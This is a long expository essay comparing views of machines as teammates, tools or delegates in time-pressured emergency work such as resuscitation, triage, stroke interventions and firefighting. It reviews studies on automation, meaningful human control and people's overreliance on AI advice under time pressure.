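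People are also poor judges of their own awareness. Endsley pooled 37 studies and found very little relation between people's ratings of their own awareness and objective measures of it. In a study of Tesla drivers that Endsley cites, 46% believed the car's Autopilot improved their situation awareness, while 45% reported more complacency. Both can be true, since a driver may look around more at some times and stop paying attention at others. A person who doesn't notice the lapse has no reason to look for more information.

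These findings are a reason not to turn clinicians or rescuers into supervisors, but a weaker reason to prefer a tool to a teammate. Endsley recommends giving people a meaningful share of the work and showing them what the machine detects, predicts and is about to do, which is close to what Klein and colleagues ask of a team player. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) explored another option, intermediate levels of automation that keep the operator involved.

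### What the word "teammate" promises

Endsley discourages even the words "intelligent" and "autonomous" because they raise unrealistic expectations. The communication researchers Victoria Groom and Clifford Nass objected to "teammate" for a similar reason. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman quotes their conclusion that "robots fail as teammates" in *Hitting the Books*, an extract from a book on human-centred AI. They argued that the word implies a robot can fill a human role, and that people react badly when it cannot.

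Groom (2008) argues in *What's the Best Role for a Robot?* that the human role requires teammates to share goals and mental models, put the group's needs before their own and trust one another, and that they need conversation to do any of this. A human rescuer wants to survive, protect colleagues and complete the mission, so the others can predict much of what the rescuer will do. A robot has a few simple goals that a person gave it. It may drive into a burning void and stay there until the fire destroys it, and Groom expects its human colleagues to feel frustrated and even betrayed if it does.

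Part of this argument is out of date. Groom wrote that no robot came close to holding a full conversation, but today's language models converse fluently. Even so, a fluent machine has no life or career at risk in the rescue. Endsley adds that natural language can make a machine harder to judge, because a confident answer can hide the source of the information, its age and any conflict with other data.

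Shneiderman argues mainly that computers are not morally or legally liable, so a person or an organisation must be responsible for what they do. The maker of the da Vinci surgical robot likewise states that the surgeon performs the operation by guiding the instruments from a console. The US Air Force replaced "unmanned" with "remotely piloted" in its name for drones to make clear who was responsible.

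Shneiderman also thinks that the teammate metaphor leads designers to neglect what computers do well. One group designed a rescue robot to describe its video in text messages, when the operator would have learned more in less time by seeing the video. A crew without time to hear 30 descriptions of possible voids might have time to look through 30 photographs, although images also take effort to interpret.

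A tool in this sense can still be highly automated. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, treats automation and human control as separate dimensions, rejecting the ten-level scale's assumption that more of one must mean less of the other. A surgical robot can be high on both, since its automation lets the surgeon make finer cuts. Shneiderman accepts low human control where there is no time to intervene, as with a pacemaker or an implanted defibrillator. The Boeing 737 MAX is an example of excessive automation. Its manual did not mention the system that acted on the aircraft's controls, and nobody had trained the pilots to override it.

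The point about liability is sound, but it settles only who answers for a mistake, not which design leads to fewer mistakes. Rescuers depend on a search dog as part of the team even though it isn't liable for anything. Changing what machines are called also won't necessarily change how people feel about them. Groom cites a study in which half the families who owned a Roomba robot vacuum cleaner developed a social relationship with it, and anecdotes about soldiers who grieve for damaged robots. Lyons and colleagues suggest that such responses may be useful, because people's inclination to cooperate socially could help them work more smoothly with a machine.

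### What the machine cannot see

A further argument for human direction is that machines depend on people for information. Monzani, Barra and colleagues (2026) draw this argument in *Cognitive Overload by Algorithm* from a simulated diabetic emergency in which specialists worked with a chatbot based on GPT-4. The chatbot could recite the guidelines correctly, but it had only the data that people gave it. It could not determine whether a surprising potassium result was real or came from a spoiled blood sample, or recognise the value of a parent's remark about what the child was normally like. Monzani and colleagues add that a team able to collect, check and enter all the necessary data during the emergency could arguably manage the case without the machine.

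A more capable model would still have this problem, because it would reason from the wrong potassium value if nothing in the data suggested an error. That is a good reason to leave the decision with people who can look at the child and question the nurse who took the blood.

But how much context a machine misses depends on how it is connected. Software could compare a result with the previous one and prompt staff to take a second sample if the change was implausible, and a microphone could pick up the parent's remark. People miss context as well. A trauma leader may not have heard the parent either, while software connected to the monitors might have a reading that nobody has mentioned. The argument therefore depends on whether the person or the software has more of the relevant information in a given case, and that could change as hospitals connect more equipment.

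### Narrow jobs in one resuscitation

Monzani and colleagues would give the machine specific, subordinate jobs, such as calculating fluid rates, flagging abnormal laboratory values, or serving as an interactive checklist. They inferred these jobs from the chatbot's problems and did not test a tool limited to them. In disaster response, ARLIS (2021), a research laboratory at the University of Maryland, describes planners who debate where to send resources while an AI system projects probable damage on a dashboard. ARLIS calls this a human-AI team, but the machine's job fits the tool view equally well.

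A tool can also be limited to summarising the facts, without recommending a treatment. Endsley reports that people tend to anchor on a machine's recommendation and then look for information that supports or contradicts it. According to Bainbridge, people also react more slowly when they follow advice than when they work out the actions themselves, and they get no practice in thinking the problem through. A tool limited to the facts would do less than the display Mastrianni and colleagues tested, which recommended treatments.

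Suppose a six-year-old who weighs 20 kg is in cardiac arrest. The hospital's protocol calls for 0.01 mg of epinephrine per kilogram every three to five minutes, from a solution containing 0.1 mg per millilitre. The work could be divided as follows.

| Job | The tool | The team |
|---|---|---|
| Dose | Calculates 20 × 0.01 = 0.2 mg, or 2 ml | Enters the weight, checks the result and gives the drug |
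| Checklist | Shows when the next dose and rhythm check are due | Records each step and decides when to depart from the schedule |
| Laboratory results | Marks values outside the normal range | Judges whether a value is real and whether to treat it |
| Summary | Lists the drugs, shocks and results so far | Decides what is wrong and what to do next |

The team gives the first dose at minute 3, and a nurse records it. The tool then shows that the next dose is due between minutes 6 and 8. At minute 7 a very high potassium result arrives, and the tool marks it in red. The nurse who took the blood says the sample may be spoiled, but the child's father mentions kidney disease, which makes a high value more plausible. The leader weighs the two remarks, neither of which appears on the tool's screen, then decides to treat the potassium at once and asks for a second sample.

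Simple jobs can still go wrong. If someone enters the child's weight as 44, in pounds instead of kilograms, the tool will calculate 0.44 mg, more than twice the correct dose. Checking the weight against the expected range for the child's age could catch this, and Shneiderman recommends such checks. Bainbridge's irony applies here too, because a team that always reads the dose from a screen will get slower at working it out, so it would need regular drills with the screen off.

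### When the situation changes

Opponents reply that a fixed division of labour suits only the situation its designer planned for. Lyons and colleagues argue that automation works well for simple, repeatable, low-risk tasks but may lose its benefits when the work is complex, fluid and risky, as most emergencies are. If the child's heart restarts at minute 9, the team's priorities change, but the tool will keep counting down to the next epinephrine dose until someone changes its mode. If a second child arrives and half the team leaves, the tool cannot take over any of their work.

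Bainbridge only partly supports the tool view. *Ironies of Automation* agrees with the criticism that giving people and machines the tasks each does best is no longer enough, because this ignores how they will work together. Bainbridge also considers a reliable automatic response necessary for failures that develop within a few seconds.

A defender of the tool view can answer that the leader should change the division of work, and that a predictable machine makes it easier to see when to do so. Bainbridge reviews older research suggesting that people want this control when they are busy. In one account from 1972, people let a computer assign most of the work when loads were light but often overrode it when loads were heavy. It is less clear whether they were right to override it. In another study, manual control gave better results on a simple task, but an autopilot did better in a complex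 cockpit simulator.

The objection that a silent tool cannot warn anyone is harder to answer. A leader who is concentrating on the child's airway may not open a summary that shows the blood pressure falling. The tool can sound an alarm, but alarms with fixed thresholds often sound at the wrong moment, and Bainbridge warned that a mass of flashing red lights confuses operators. To warn the team only when it would help, the machine would have to follow the team's work and estimate what people had missed, which is much of what supporters of the teammate view want machines to do.

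### Evidence that would count against the view

A direct test would compare two groups of resuscitation teams using the same software and data. In one group, the software would only calculate, list and flag. In the other, it would also offer information unasked and take over tasks when the team was stretched. The simulated cases would include a spoiled sample, an important remark from a parent, a sudden change in the patient's condition and a software failure. If the tool view is right, the second group should do worse when context is missing or the software fails. If that group treated patients sooner, caught the spoiled sample as often and recovered equally well from the software failure, there would be little reason to restrict the software to the narrower role.

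One afternoon in a simulator is too short to test Bainbridge's argument about practice, because skills take much longer to fade. Researchers would have to take people who had supervised a machine for months and people who had done the same work by hand, and compare how well they coped when the machine stopped. They could test the concern about responsibility by asking team members, after each case, who was supposed to check the dose. If people who worked with the more active machine answered as clearly as the others, there would be much less reason to worry that the teammate metaphor blurs responsibility.

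## The view that some decisions should be handed to the machine

The teammate and tool views both keep a person close to every important decision. Supporters of delegation think this can do harm when a decision loses value while the machine waits for an answer. They want people to decide in advance when the machine may act, what it may do and when it must stop, and then let it act without waiting for approval.

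An implanted defibrillator, one of the cases in which Shneiderman accepts low human control, already treats patients without waiting for human approval. A doctor programs the heart rates at which it should treat. When it detects a dangerous rhythm, it gives a shock immediately, because the patient may lose consciousness within seconds. Engineers call this a closed loop, meaning that the device measures the body, acts, and measures again to determine whether to act further. It sometimes gives a painful shock to a patient who did not need one, but a patient with a lethal rhythm will die without treatment.

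### When waiting costs more than a mistake

A simple calculation shows when a less accurate machine should go first. The numbers are only illustrative. A machine picks the right treatment 80% of the time and acts at once, while a doctor picks it 90% of the time but only after a delay. Let the right treatment, given at once, be worth 1 and a wrong one 0. If the delay destroys a share d of the benefit, the machine's average result is 0.8 and the doctor's is 0.9 × (1 − d). The machine does better when

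d > 1 − 0.8/0.9 ≈ 0.11

The machine should act if waiting for a doctor would lose more than about 11% of the benefit. If the benefit falls by two percentage points a minute, a doctor who needs six minutes is too slow, because the wait loses 12%.

This assumes that a wrong treatment does no harm. If it does harm h, on the same scale as the benefit, the machine's average result is 0.8 − 0.2h and the doctor's is 0.9 × (1 − d) − 0.1h, where d is the share of the benefit lost to the doctor's delay. The machine does better only when d is greater than (1 + h)/9. If a wrong treatment does as much harm as a right one does good, the delay has to destroy more than 22% of the benefit. If it does three times as much harm, the figure is 44%. Above four times, the machine's average result is worse than leaving the patient untreated, so it should not act however late the doctor is.

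Errors do less harm when people can undo them. If a machine places a casualty too high in the queue for treatment, a medic can move them back down, but a surgeon cannot put back a healthy organ removed by mistake. This favours giving the machine decisions that someone can still correct, even if it is equally accurate on other decisions.

The decision to delegate also depends on more than accuracy and delay. According to *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, a person has to weigh how accurate the machine's beliefs are, how closely its values match the person's own, and its reach, meaning the actions open to it. Trusting a machine with every kind of problem would require nearly perfect values and complete confidence in its judgement, which people rarely have grounds for. Reach is often the easiest to control. A defibrillator, for example, can do little except pace or shock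 a heart, so trusting it does not require it to have good values in general.

### Triage without an agreed right answer

Triage, the sorting of casualties by urgency, is an obvious task to hand to a machine, because a medic who spends three minutes assessing one casualty keeps all the others waiting. But experts may disagree about whom to treat first, and without an agreed answer, nobody can tell whether a machine is right 80% of the time.

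DARPA (2022) set up its In the Moment programme for decisions of this kind. The programme measures how closely an algorithm's choices match those of a trusted human decision-maker. DARPA (2023) planned to begin with triage in small military units and then move on to mass-casualty events. Kitware, one of the companies that built the algorithms, reports in *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* that the second phase began in April 2025, added cyber security, and aimed to delegate decisions without a person overseeing each one.

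Researchers first use a set of test decisions to score a person on several attributes. These include how far the person favours casualties from their own unit, how far they favour patients who were not to blame for the situation, how much they protect their own safety, and whether they stay with a patient or search for more. A language model then rates how strongly each option reflects each attribute, and a formula selects the option closest to the person's scores. For example, a medic might score 0.2 out of 1 for favouring their own unit. If treating a comrade first rates 0.9 and treating a stranger first rates 0.1, the formula picks the stranger, because 0.1 is closer to 0.2.

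The programme's evaluators tested this with 64 military medical staff, mostly combat medics. McVay, de Visser and colleagues report in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making* that participants trusted a machine more when its decisions resembled their own, though the correlation was weak, at about 0.2. When participants had to delegate to either a machine matched to them or an unmatched one, they chose the matched one 85% of the time. This equals Kitware's stated target for the second phase, which was to raise the share from 60% to 85%.

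The medics chose between two machines, so the 85% figure shows which one they prefer, not whether they would rather delegate than decide for themselves. It is not evidence that patients would do better, either. Resemblance is also a questionable goal for some attributes. A medic who favours their own unit may well trust a machine that does the same, but a wounded person from outside that unit has good reason not to trust it.

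### Machines that find and assess casualties

The DARPA Triage Challenge, a three-year contest, has given machines a job with right answers. Teams send drones and ground robots into a staged disaster to find casualties and identify their injuries. In the 2024 event, described in DARPA's *Challenge Event 1*, they had 20 to 30 minutes to assess everyone while staying at least a metre from the casualties. For the next phase, DARPA required full autonomy and added walking casualties and conditions that interfered with the sensors.

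In a 2025 competition, teams earned points for each part of an injury they identified correctly and lost points for wrong reports, according to DARPA. This penalty plays the same role as h in the calculation above. The winner was DART, a drone system that the US research organisation Battelle tested on actors and manikins. It scored 536 in one run but 192 in the other, where two lower-ranked teams scored almost 280. Someone who authorised DART to work alone because it had the best total could therefore have been relying on a weaker system than the alternatives on the day.

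The 2026 final of the DARPA Triage Challenge simulated a tornado that had struck an open-air market. The 54 casualties were in collapsed buildings and basements, slumped in cars, or walking around asking for help. Violante (2026) reports in *DARPA Triage Challenge, vince RoboScout con droni e robot Spot* that the University of Maryland's RoboScout team won the $1.5 million prize with custom-built drones and three Spot robot dogs. DARPA split the final into two lanes. In one, machines went through separate tests of finding casualties, assessing them quickly, examining their injuries in detail and measuring vital signs. In the other, the score depended on how well machines and medics worked together.

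The robots still miss things that a medic would find by touch. A speaker in Tech Briefs' *DARPA Pushes AI Into the Hardest Medical Decisions* explains that they don't roll a casualty over and feel the back for blood, as medics often do. *Multimodal Bayesian Network for Robust Assessment of Casualties in Autonomous Triage* (2025), which describes a system tested at the contest, recommends keeping it as a support for expert responders. Since a wrong report does little harm if a medic examines the casualty soon afterwards, the contest is good evidence for delegating the search and a first look, but much weaker evidence for delegating treatment.

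A newer contest, DARPA's *Surgical*, focuses on treatment. It offers $3.5 million in prizes for robots that assist trauma surgeons and eventually operate alone. The rationale is that there may be no surgeon for hours after a mass casualty event. But many surgical errors cannot be reversed, so the robots would have to be much more accurate than a machine that only sorts patients.

### When radio contact fails

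A robot deep inside a building may lose contact with its operator, and then nobody can approve its actions. One response is to improve the link. Newsroom America's *DHS Tests Robot Dog and Wireless Networks to Extend First Responders' Reach* (2026) describes a US government trial in El Paso, where first responders assessed a remote-controlled robot dog and mobile networks for places with unreliable radio coverage. This approach keeps a person in charge only while the network works.

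If the link fails anyway, the robot needs an instruction it received earlier. It could stop, return to the last place where it had a signal, or search for five more minutes and then return. Even stopping carries a risk, because a robot that stops on a staircase may block the crew's way out. The operator therefore has to choose the rule with the building in mind. Since the robot must act on that rule while out of contact, a team that wants humans to make every decision still has to delegate this one.

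### What happens when people keep the last word

Contests show whether a machine can do a job alone. Researchers can find out whether it should work alone by varying how much a person controls while keeping the job and the machine the same.

The target-detection experiment in *Teammates Instead of Tools* made such a comparison. Its 41 participants had an average age of 24, and most had little or no drone experience. Each flew four five-minute missions and, at the end of each one, chose a route free of enemies for a convoy. The researchers programmed the agents to miss two targets and mislabel two others in each mission.

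| Average result | Manual: person labels | Advice: agent suggests | Consent: person confirms | Veto: agent acts, person may change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets correct | 84.3% | 85.0% | 89.1% | 88.5% |
| Workload (NASA-TLX) | 61.2 | 60.8 | 54.0 | 52.6 |
| Distress score | 10.1 | 10.6 | 7.4 | 8.0 |
| People who chose a wrong route | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Participants performed better, with less stress and workload, when the agents labelled the targets than when they only gave advice or didn't help with labels. This supports moving some of the work to the machine. But *Teammates Instead of Tools* found no reliable difference in performance, stress or workload between having the agents ask for consent and letting them go ahead unless the person vetoed the action. With the veto, participants also left more of the agents' labelling mistakes uncorrected. Requiring the person's approval therefore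 seems to have had almost no drawback here. That could change with forty agents instead of four, or if a target disappeared within two seconds.

*Clinician-AI Collaboration in Endovascular Neurointerventions* (Fischer, Robertshaw and colleagues, November 2026) tested more forms of shared control, with a physical robot. After some strokes, a doctor threads a wire through the arteries towards the brain so that a device can remove the clot, and brain cells die while the patient waits. In the study, ten specialists in this procedure, one trainee radiologist and two medical students steered a wire through a 3D-printed copy of a patient's arteries while watching it on live X-ray. They had four minutes per attempt. The study used a real AI that had been trained only in simulation.

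| Who moved the wire | Attempts that reached the target |
|---|---|
| Clinician by hand | 100% |
| Clinician through the robot, without AI | 95% |
| Clinician through the robot, with AI advice on screen | 92–97% |
| AI pushed, clinician rotated | 38% |
| AI rotated, clinician pushed | 92–97% |
| AI took over for a fixed section | 92% |
| AI took over while the clinician held down a button | 97% |
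| AI alone | 23% |

It mattered a great deal whether the clinician or the AI pushed the wire. When the AI pushed and the clinician turned, the AI could advance the wire before the clinician had finished turning it, and it sometimes trapped the wire in the wrong artery. When the clinician pushed and the AI turned, the clinician could wait at a fork until the tip pointed the right way. Participants particularly liked the button, which they often held down at the start or near a difficult fork and released when the wire went wrong. Working alone, the AI could not recover once it had entered a wrong branch.

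None of the shared modes reliably beat the robot without AI, though, and eight of the 11 radiologists liked working by hand best. Working by hand always came last in the session, so it may have benefited from practice. The printed arteries also had no blood flow and did not stretch, which limits how far the percentages apply to patients.

The same AI had succeeded in 81% of attempts in simulation, almost exactly the accuracy of the machine in the delay calculation. At that rate, letting it act alone would be justified if waiting for a clinician who succeeds 95% of the time destroyed more than about 15% of the benefit. At the 23% success rate from the physical model, waiting would have to destroy about 76%, even before counting the harm from errors. Anyone who sets the machine's limits in advance therefore needs to know its accuracy where it will be used.

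The AI alone was no faster than a specialist who was already there. Its successful attempts took a median of 60 seconds, compared with 29 by hand. Handing the decision to the AI could save time only in a hospital without a specialist. Specialists are scarce, and Fischer and colleagues put the number in the UK at 123. But a specialist could also control the robot from another city, which removes much of the delay without handing over the decision if the connection is good.

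### Can people control a decision in advance?

The main objection to delegation is that it may leave nobody in meaningful control. Verhagen's (2026) Delft University of Technology dissertation, *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming*, draws on two conditions from philosophy for such control. Tracking requires the machine's behaviour to respond to the moral reasons that matter in the situation. Tracing requires at least one person who designs or works with the machine to understand what it can do and their own moral responsibility for it.

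Rules that people set in advance can satisfy tracing. A fire commander who sets a robot's limits after studying what it does at those limits can reasonably answer for the result. Tracking is harder to satisfy because the rules must account for reasons that come up months later, during a fire. The commander may have planned for one trapped adult but not for two children on different floors.

The Delft work tries to solve this by planning when a person must step in. Firefighters in Rotterdam already use robots to explore and extinguish fires in buildings that are too dangerous to enter. Operators mostly steer such robots by remote control. Verhagen's design would let the robot make ordinary decisions alone and pass on the morally sensitive ones, meaning those that could affect someone's welfare, rights or values. It would work in four steps:

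1. Before any fire, people answer questions about example situations. Designers use the answers to work out which features make a situation morally sensitive, such as the number of victims, how long the fire has burned and the risk of collapse.
2. During the fire, the robot checks the situation for these features.
3. If the situation is not sensitive, the robot decides and explains its choice. If it is, the robot describes what is at stake and leaves the decision to the operator.
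4. The operator watches throughout and can take back any decision.

The robot could, for instance, choose its own way around a fallen cupboard. If it found a victim under a ceiling that might collapse, it would ask the operator whether to send in firefighters.

The dangerous failure occurs when the robot treats a sensitive situation as ordinary. Verhagen counts a hit when the operator notices and takes the decision back, and a miss when the operator does not. The hit rate is the share of these decisions that the operator takes back, so an operator who takes back seven of ten has a hit rate of 70%. Taking back a decision when the situation was ordinary counts as a false alarm.

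Verhagen discussed these measures with five experts on meaningful human control in an online session of about 90 minutes. All five thought that misses by an overloaded operator indicate a lack of control, even if the operator had the authority to intervene. Two said that false alarms matter much less than misses. This is reasonable if the only concern is who is responsible, but in a fire each false alarm also makes the robot wait for a person, and decisions were delegated to the robot to avoid that wait.

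The experts also pointed out that a good result does not prove that a person was in control, and that a person in control can make a bad decision. To answer the objection, supporters of delegation therefore have to show who understood and accepted the risks, as well as that the machine saves more lives.

In a later experiment in the dissertation, people preferred being more involved to giving the machine more autonomy. They also took on more moral responsibility when the machine explained the possible consequences of a decision. Verhagen then designed a firefighting robot that proposes its next stop, explains the choice and drives there by itself. The operator can judge the destination without steering through smoke by camera, which uses limited time better than approving every turn.

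Such a design still needs a rule for what the robot does when nobody answers. If it asks whether to leave one victim and look for others, and gets no reply for 20 seconds, it will either stay or move on. Whoever programmed that default has made a moral decision about a victim they never saw. A supporter of delegation can reply that it is better to make such a decision calmly beforehand than in seconds over a radio. This argument is convincing for situations the planners foresaw and rehearsed, but much less so for the two children on different floors.

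### Where the three views part

The three views lead to different expectations about how people and machines will behave under time pressure, and researchers can test these.

| Question | Machine as teammate | Machine as tool | Machine as delegate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will hurried people rely on it when they should? | Yes, if they work closely with it and learn its limits | More often, if it gives them facts and leaves the judgement to them | Often not, so their approval may add delay without adding safety |
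| Is communication worth its cost? | Yes, because timely messages prevent questions and surprises | Only when people ask for information or face a clear danger | Less often, because people agree the rules beforehand |
| Who should adapt when the work changes? | The machine, by noticing strain and adjusting its help | The leader, by giving a predictable machine new instructions | The machine, within limits that people set earlier |
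| Who catches errors? | People and machine check each other | A person checks before anything happens | Designers limit the damage, and people correct what they can afterwards |

The views also differ on what would count as success in real services. Supporters of the teammate view would look for teams that coordinate better and notice problems sooner. Supporters of the tool view would look for staff who can still do the work themselves, and get good results, when the machine fails. Supporters of delegation would look at how much sooner people get help and how often a machine acting alone harms someone whom a slower human decision would have spared.

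## Whether time pressure makes people follow the machine too readily

Supporters of the three views disagree about whether hurried people will rely on a machine when they should. Some researchers treat part of the answer as settled. *Offloading Score* (2026) says there is robust evidence that time pressure makes people rely more on outside tools, and uses this effect to check a new measure of reliance. Twenty people had one hour to build a web application with AI tools of their choice, and another 20 had four hours. If the measure was valid, the one-hour group should have scored higher.

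The results of the experiments it cites are more mixed than that. Relying on a machine more is different from relying on it too much. A doctor with ten seconds to decide can consider less information than one with ten minutes, so it can be right to rely more on software that works equally well in both cases. Time pressure causes overreliance only if people accept wrong advice that they would have rejected with more time. To show this, researchers have to compare similar decisions with and without time pressure.

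### How advice becomes an anchor

The usual explanation for overreliance under time pressure is anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first answer one sees. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described it in 1974. People start from the anchor and adjust away from it, but adjusting takes effort, so they tend to stop once they reach an answer that seems plausible. A doctor who sees a recommended dose of 300 units when the right dose is 100 may adjust down only to 200, or only to 250 with less time.

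The anchor depends on when people see the machine's advice. In an advice-before design, they see the advice together with the case, so the advice is the anchor. In an advice-after design, they first commit to their own answer, which becomes the anchor, and may change it after seeing the advice. If anchoring is the main cause, time pressure should make people follow the machine more in the first design and less in the second.

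Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, describe anchoring as a distortion of Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a belief on new evidence. In terms of odds, their model is

final odds = (prior odds)^γ × (odds from the case)^α × (odds from the advice)^β

An unbiased person has all three exponents equal to 1, and an anchored person has a β above 1. Suppose a doctor has no initial view on whether a child needs blood, so the prior odds are 1. The examination favours a transfusion by 3 to 1. The machine advises against it, and its record makes that advice worth 2 to 1. An unbiased doctor arrives at 3/2, or 1.5 to 1 in favour, and orders the blood. A doctor with a β of 2 arrives at 3/2², or 0.75 to 1, and does not order it. In terms of the evidence models described earlier, a person with a β of 1 treats the advice as one more finding, while a person with a very large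 β stops searching once the advice arrives.

Rastogi and colleagues tested how the time available affected 47 online workers who predicted whether students would pass a course. The workers practised on 15 students and were told that the AI was 85% accurate. They then judged 36 more students with the AI's prediction on the screen from the start. For eight of these, the researchers had reversed a correct prediction. Each worker had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per student, depending on the block.

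Workers rejected the reversed, and therefore wrong, predictions 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. This fits anchoring, but the estimate is rough because each worker saw only two reversed predictions at each time limit. The rejection rate could rise by anywhere from 0.1 to 1.8 percentage points per extra second. Everyone received advice, so the experiment can't show how many hurried workers would have made the same mistake without it.

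In a second experiment, Rastogi and colleagues gave people 25 seconds when the AI had low confidence and 10 seconds when it had high confidence. Overall accuracy was about the same as with other ways of dividing the time. But when people could also see the AI's confidence, they got better at rejecting its low-confidence predictions when those were wrong. A trauma team could use the same idea to decide which recommendations to spend more time checking, provided that the software tends to be less confident when it is wrong.

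### A medicine puzzle with and without a clock

Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, directly compared giving people AI advice before they decided with giving it after they had made a first answer. They also tested giving advice in a random mixture of ways and giving none. Online participants prescribed medicines for imaginary sick aliens. Each alien came with a list of symptoms and its own rules linking symptoms to medicines, so the task was a logic puzzle that needed no medical knowledge. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time, and gave a short reason.

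Two on-screen clocks created the time pressure. One counted down the session, and the other gave a recommended 60 seconds for each alien. The second clock turned red at zero, but participants could carry on.

In the first experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without the clocks. Those who saw advice first followed inferior or wrong recommendations 51% of the time without the clocks and 56% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. But people kept hurrying after the clocks disappeared, which made the two conditions harder to compare. Swaroop and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with 316 people, who each worked for 20 minutes either entirely with the clocks or entirely without them.

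| Average result (without clocks → with clocks) | No advice | Advice before | Advice after | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy score (0 to 1) | 0.66 → 0.51 | 0.77 → 0.74 | 0.79 → 0.76 | 0.73 → 0.73 |
| Seconds per alien | 86 → 44 | 76 → 41 | 79 → 55 | 76 → 54 |
| Followed inferior or wrong advice | – | 41% → 59% | 36% → 44% | 50% → 44% |

This time the pressure clearly made people who saw the advice first more likely to follow it when it was inferior or wrong. The increase was smaller among people who answered before seeing the advice, and Swaroop and colleagues describe it as marginal. The advice-first group also became faster than the other group.

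Part of the rise from 41% to 59% may have little to do with the advice. An inferior medicine was still a partly correct answer, and someone in a hurry might find it first and stop looking. This would count as following the machine whenever the AI recommended the same medicine. The accuracy of people without advice fell sharply under time pressure, so hurry alone evidently caused many mistakes.

That fall also means the advice helped more under time pressure. Seeing the advice first raised the accuracy score by 0.11 without the clocks and by 0.23 with them. On average, hurried participants gained from relying on the AI even though they followed more of its mistakes. This might not hold in a hospital, because the puzzle gave zero points for a wrong medicine and subtracted nothing for harm to the patient. As in the calculation about delegation, enough harm from each error would turn the average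 gain into a loss.

How often a machine gives advice may also affect how readily people follow it. Without time pressure, when bad advice came first, people in the mixture group followed it more often than people who saw advice first on every puzzle. Swaroop and colleagues call this a scarcity effect. It disappeared under time pressure, possibly because hurried people were already relying heavily on the AI.

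### When people answer before they see the advice

Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, studied only cases where people answered before seeing the AI's advice. The participants had no special expertise in the tasks, which included counting and spatial reasoning. The researchers separately limited the time for a first answer and the time for reconsidering it. According to Swaroop and colleagues, a shorter first stage did not consistently change how much people relied on the AI, while a shorter second stage usually made them rely on it less. This is consistent with anchoring, in which people who lack time to reconsider keep their own answer whether or not the machine's is better.

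Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, also had people answer before and after seeing the AI's answer, but got a less clear result. They asked 302 online workers whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, and the AI was wrong on half of the 24 reviews. For some reviews, the workers earned a 50-cent bonus only if they answered correctly within 30 seconds. They rushed more than they needed to, taking about 20 seconds on average.

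Under the time limit, workers became worse at keeping a correct first answer when the AI contradicted it. One group also saw a fluent explanation of the AI's answer, which ChatGPT wrote to justify whichever label it was given. Under time pressure, this group also became worse at accepting correct advice. Greater deference to the AI can't explain both changes, because it would have led these workers to correct more of their own mistakes. They seem to have become worse at telling good advice from bad.

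The task may explain why these workers, unlike Cao and colleagues' participants, did not hold on to their first answers. In earlier tests, people could spot fake reviews only 55% of the time, little better than chance, so the workers had little reason to defend their first answers. A clinician who has just felt a rigid abdomen has much more reason to defend an initial judgement.

Haduong and Smith also tested a different kind of pressure, in which workers lost 80 cents for each wrong answer. The workers spent 40% longer on the first answer and 10% longer considering the advice, but their accuracy hardly changed. The experiment tested this penalty and time pressure separately, whereas people in an emergency face a deadline and serious consequences for mistakes together. The fear of a serious mistake might offset some of the haste or simply add to the stress.

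### Pathologists with ten seconds per image

All the participants so far were laypeople. Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024), in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, and Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, report the same experiment with 28 pathology experts, more than half of whom had over 15 years of experience. Working online, the experts estimated what percentage of the cells in each of 20 tissue images belonged to a tumour. Laboratories use such estimates to decide whether a sample contains enough tumour DNA for a genetic test. Two weeks later, the experts judged the same images again with a real AI's estimate on the screen.

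The experts had a ten-second countdown for half the images in each round. The image blurred after 7.5 seconds, but they could still enter an answer after the countdown ended. Rosbach and colleagues concede that this differs from a pathologist's usual time pressure, which comes from having many slides to finish. The countdown also lacks the immediate danger to a patient that a trauma team faces.

The researchers measured reliance with a variant of the weight of advice that always lies between 0 and 1:

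reliance = |final − initial| / (|final − advice| + |final − initial|)

If an expert first estimated 20%, the AI estimated 40% and the expert's final answer was 30%, the reliance score is 10/(10 + 10), or 0.5. The score equals the ordinary weight of advice when the final answer falls between the expert's first estimate and the AI's. Rosbach and colleagues reported in 2024 that the score rose from 0.49 without the countdown to 0.55 with it.

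This is a real sign that experts lean on the machine more when they are short of time, but the rise is not necessarily a mistake. When two estimates have independent errors and neither leans consistently high or low, the most accurate average gives the machine a weight of

h² / (h² + m²)

where h and m are the typical errors of the human and the machine. If the errors are equal, the best weight is 0.5. Without the AI, the countdown raised the pathologists' average error from 13.6 percentage points to 15.3. If the AI's typical error were 13.6 points throughout, the best weight for its advice would rise from 0.50 to 0.56. The AI's true error may have been different, and experts and software can misjudge the same images, so this is only an illustration. But it shows that a sensible person could respond to the countdown with a change of about the size that the researchers observed.

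The two-week gap adds another uncertainty, because an expert's estimate can change over that time without any influence from the AI. If the expert who first said 20% ignored the AI, looked at the image afresh and said 26%, the formula would still give a score of 6/(14 + 6), or 0.3. Rushed estimates vary more, so this variation could account for some of the rise under the countdown.

The 2024 paper mainly examined confirmation bias, which here means giving more weight to advice that agrees with one's own mistaken estimate. The pathologists showed this bias. When the AI's answer was close to their first estimate and wrong in the same direction, it influenced their final answer more than that estimate did, and when it was far from their estimate, it had slightly less influence than the estimate. Rosbach and colleagues expected the countdown to make the bias worse, but it appeared to weaken it.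 They suggest that hurried experts relied on the AI whether or not it agreed with them.

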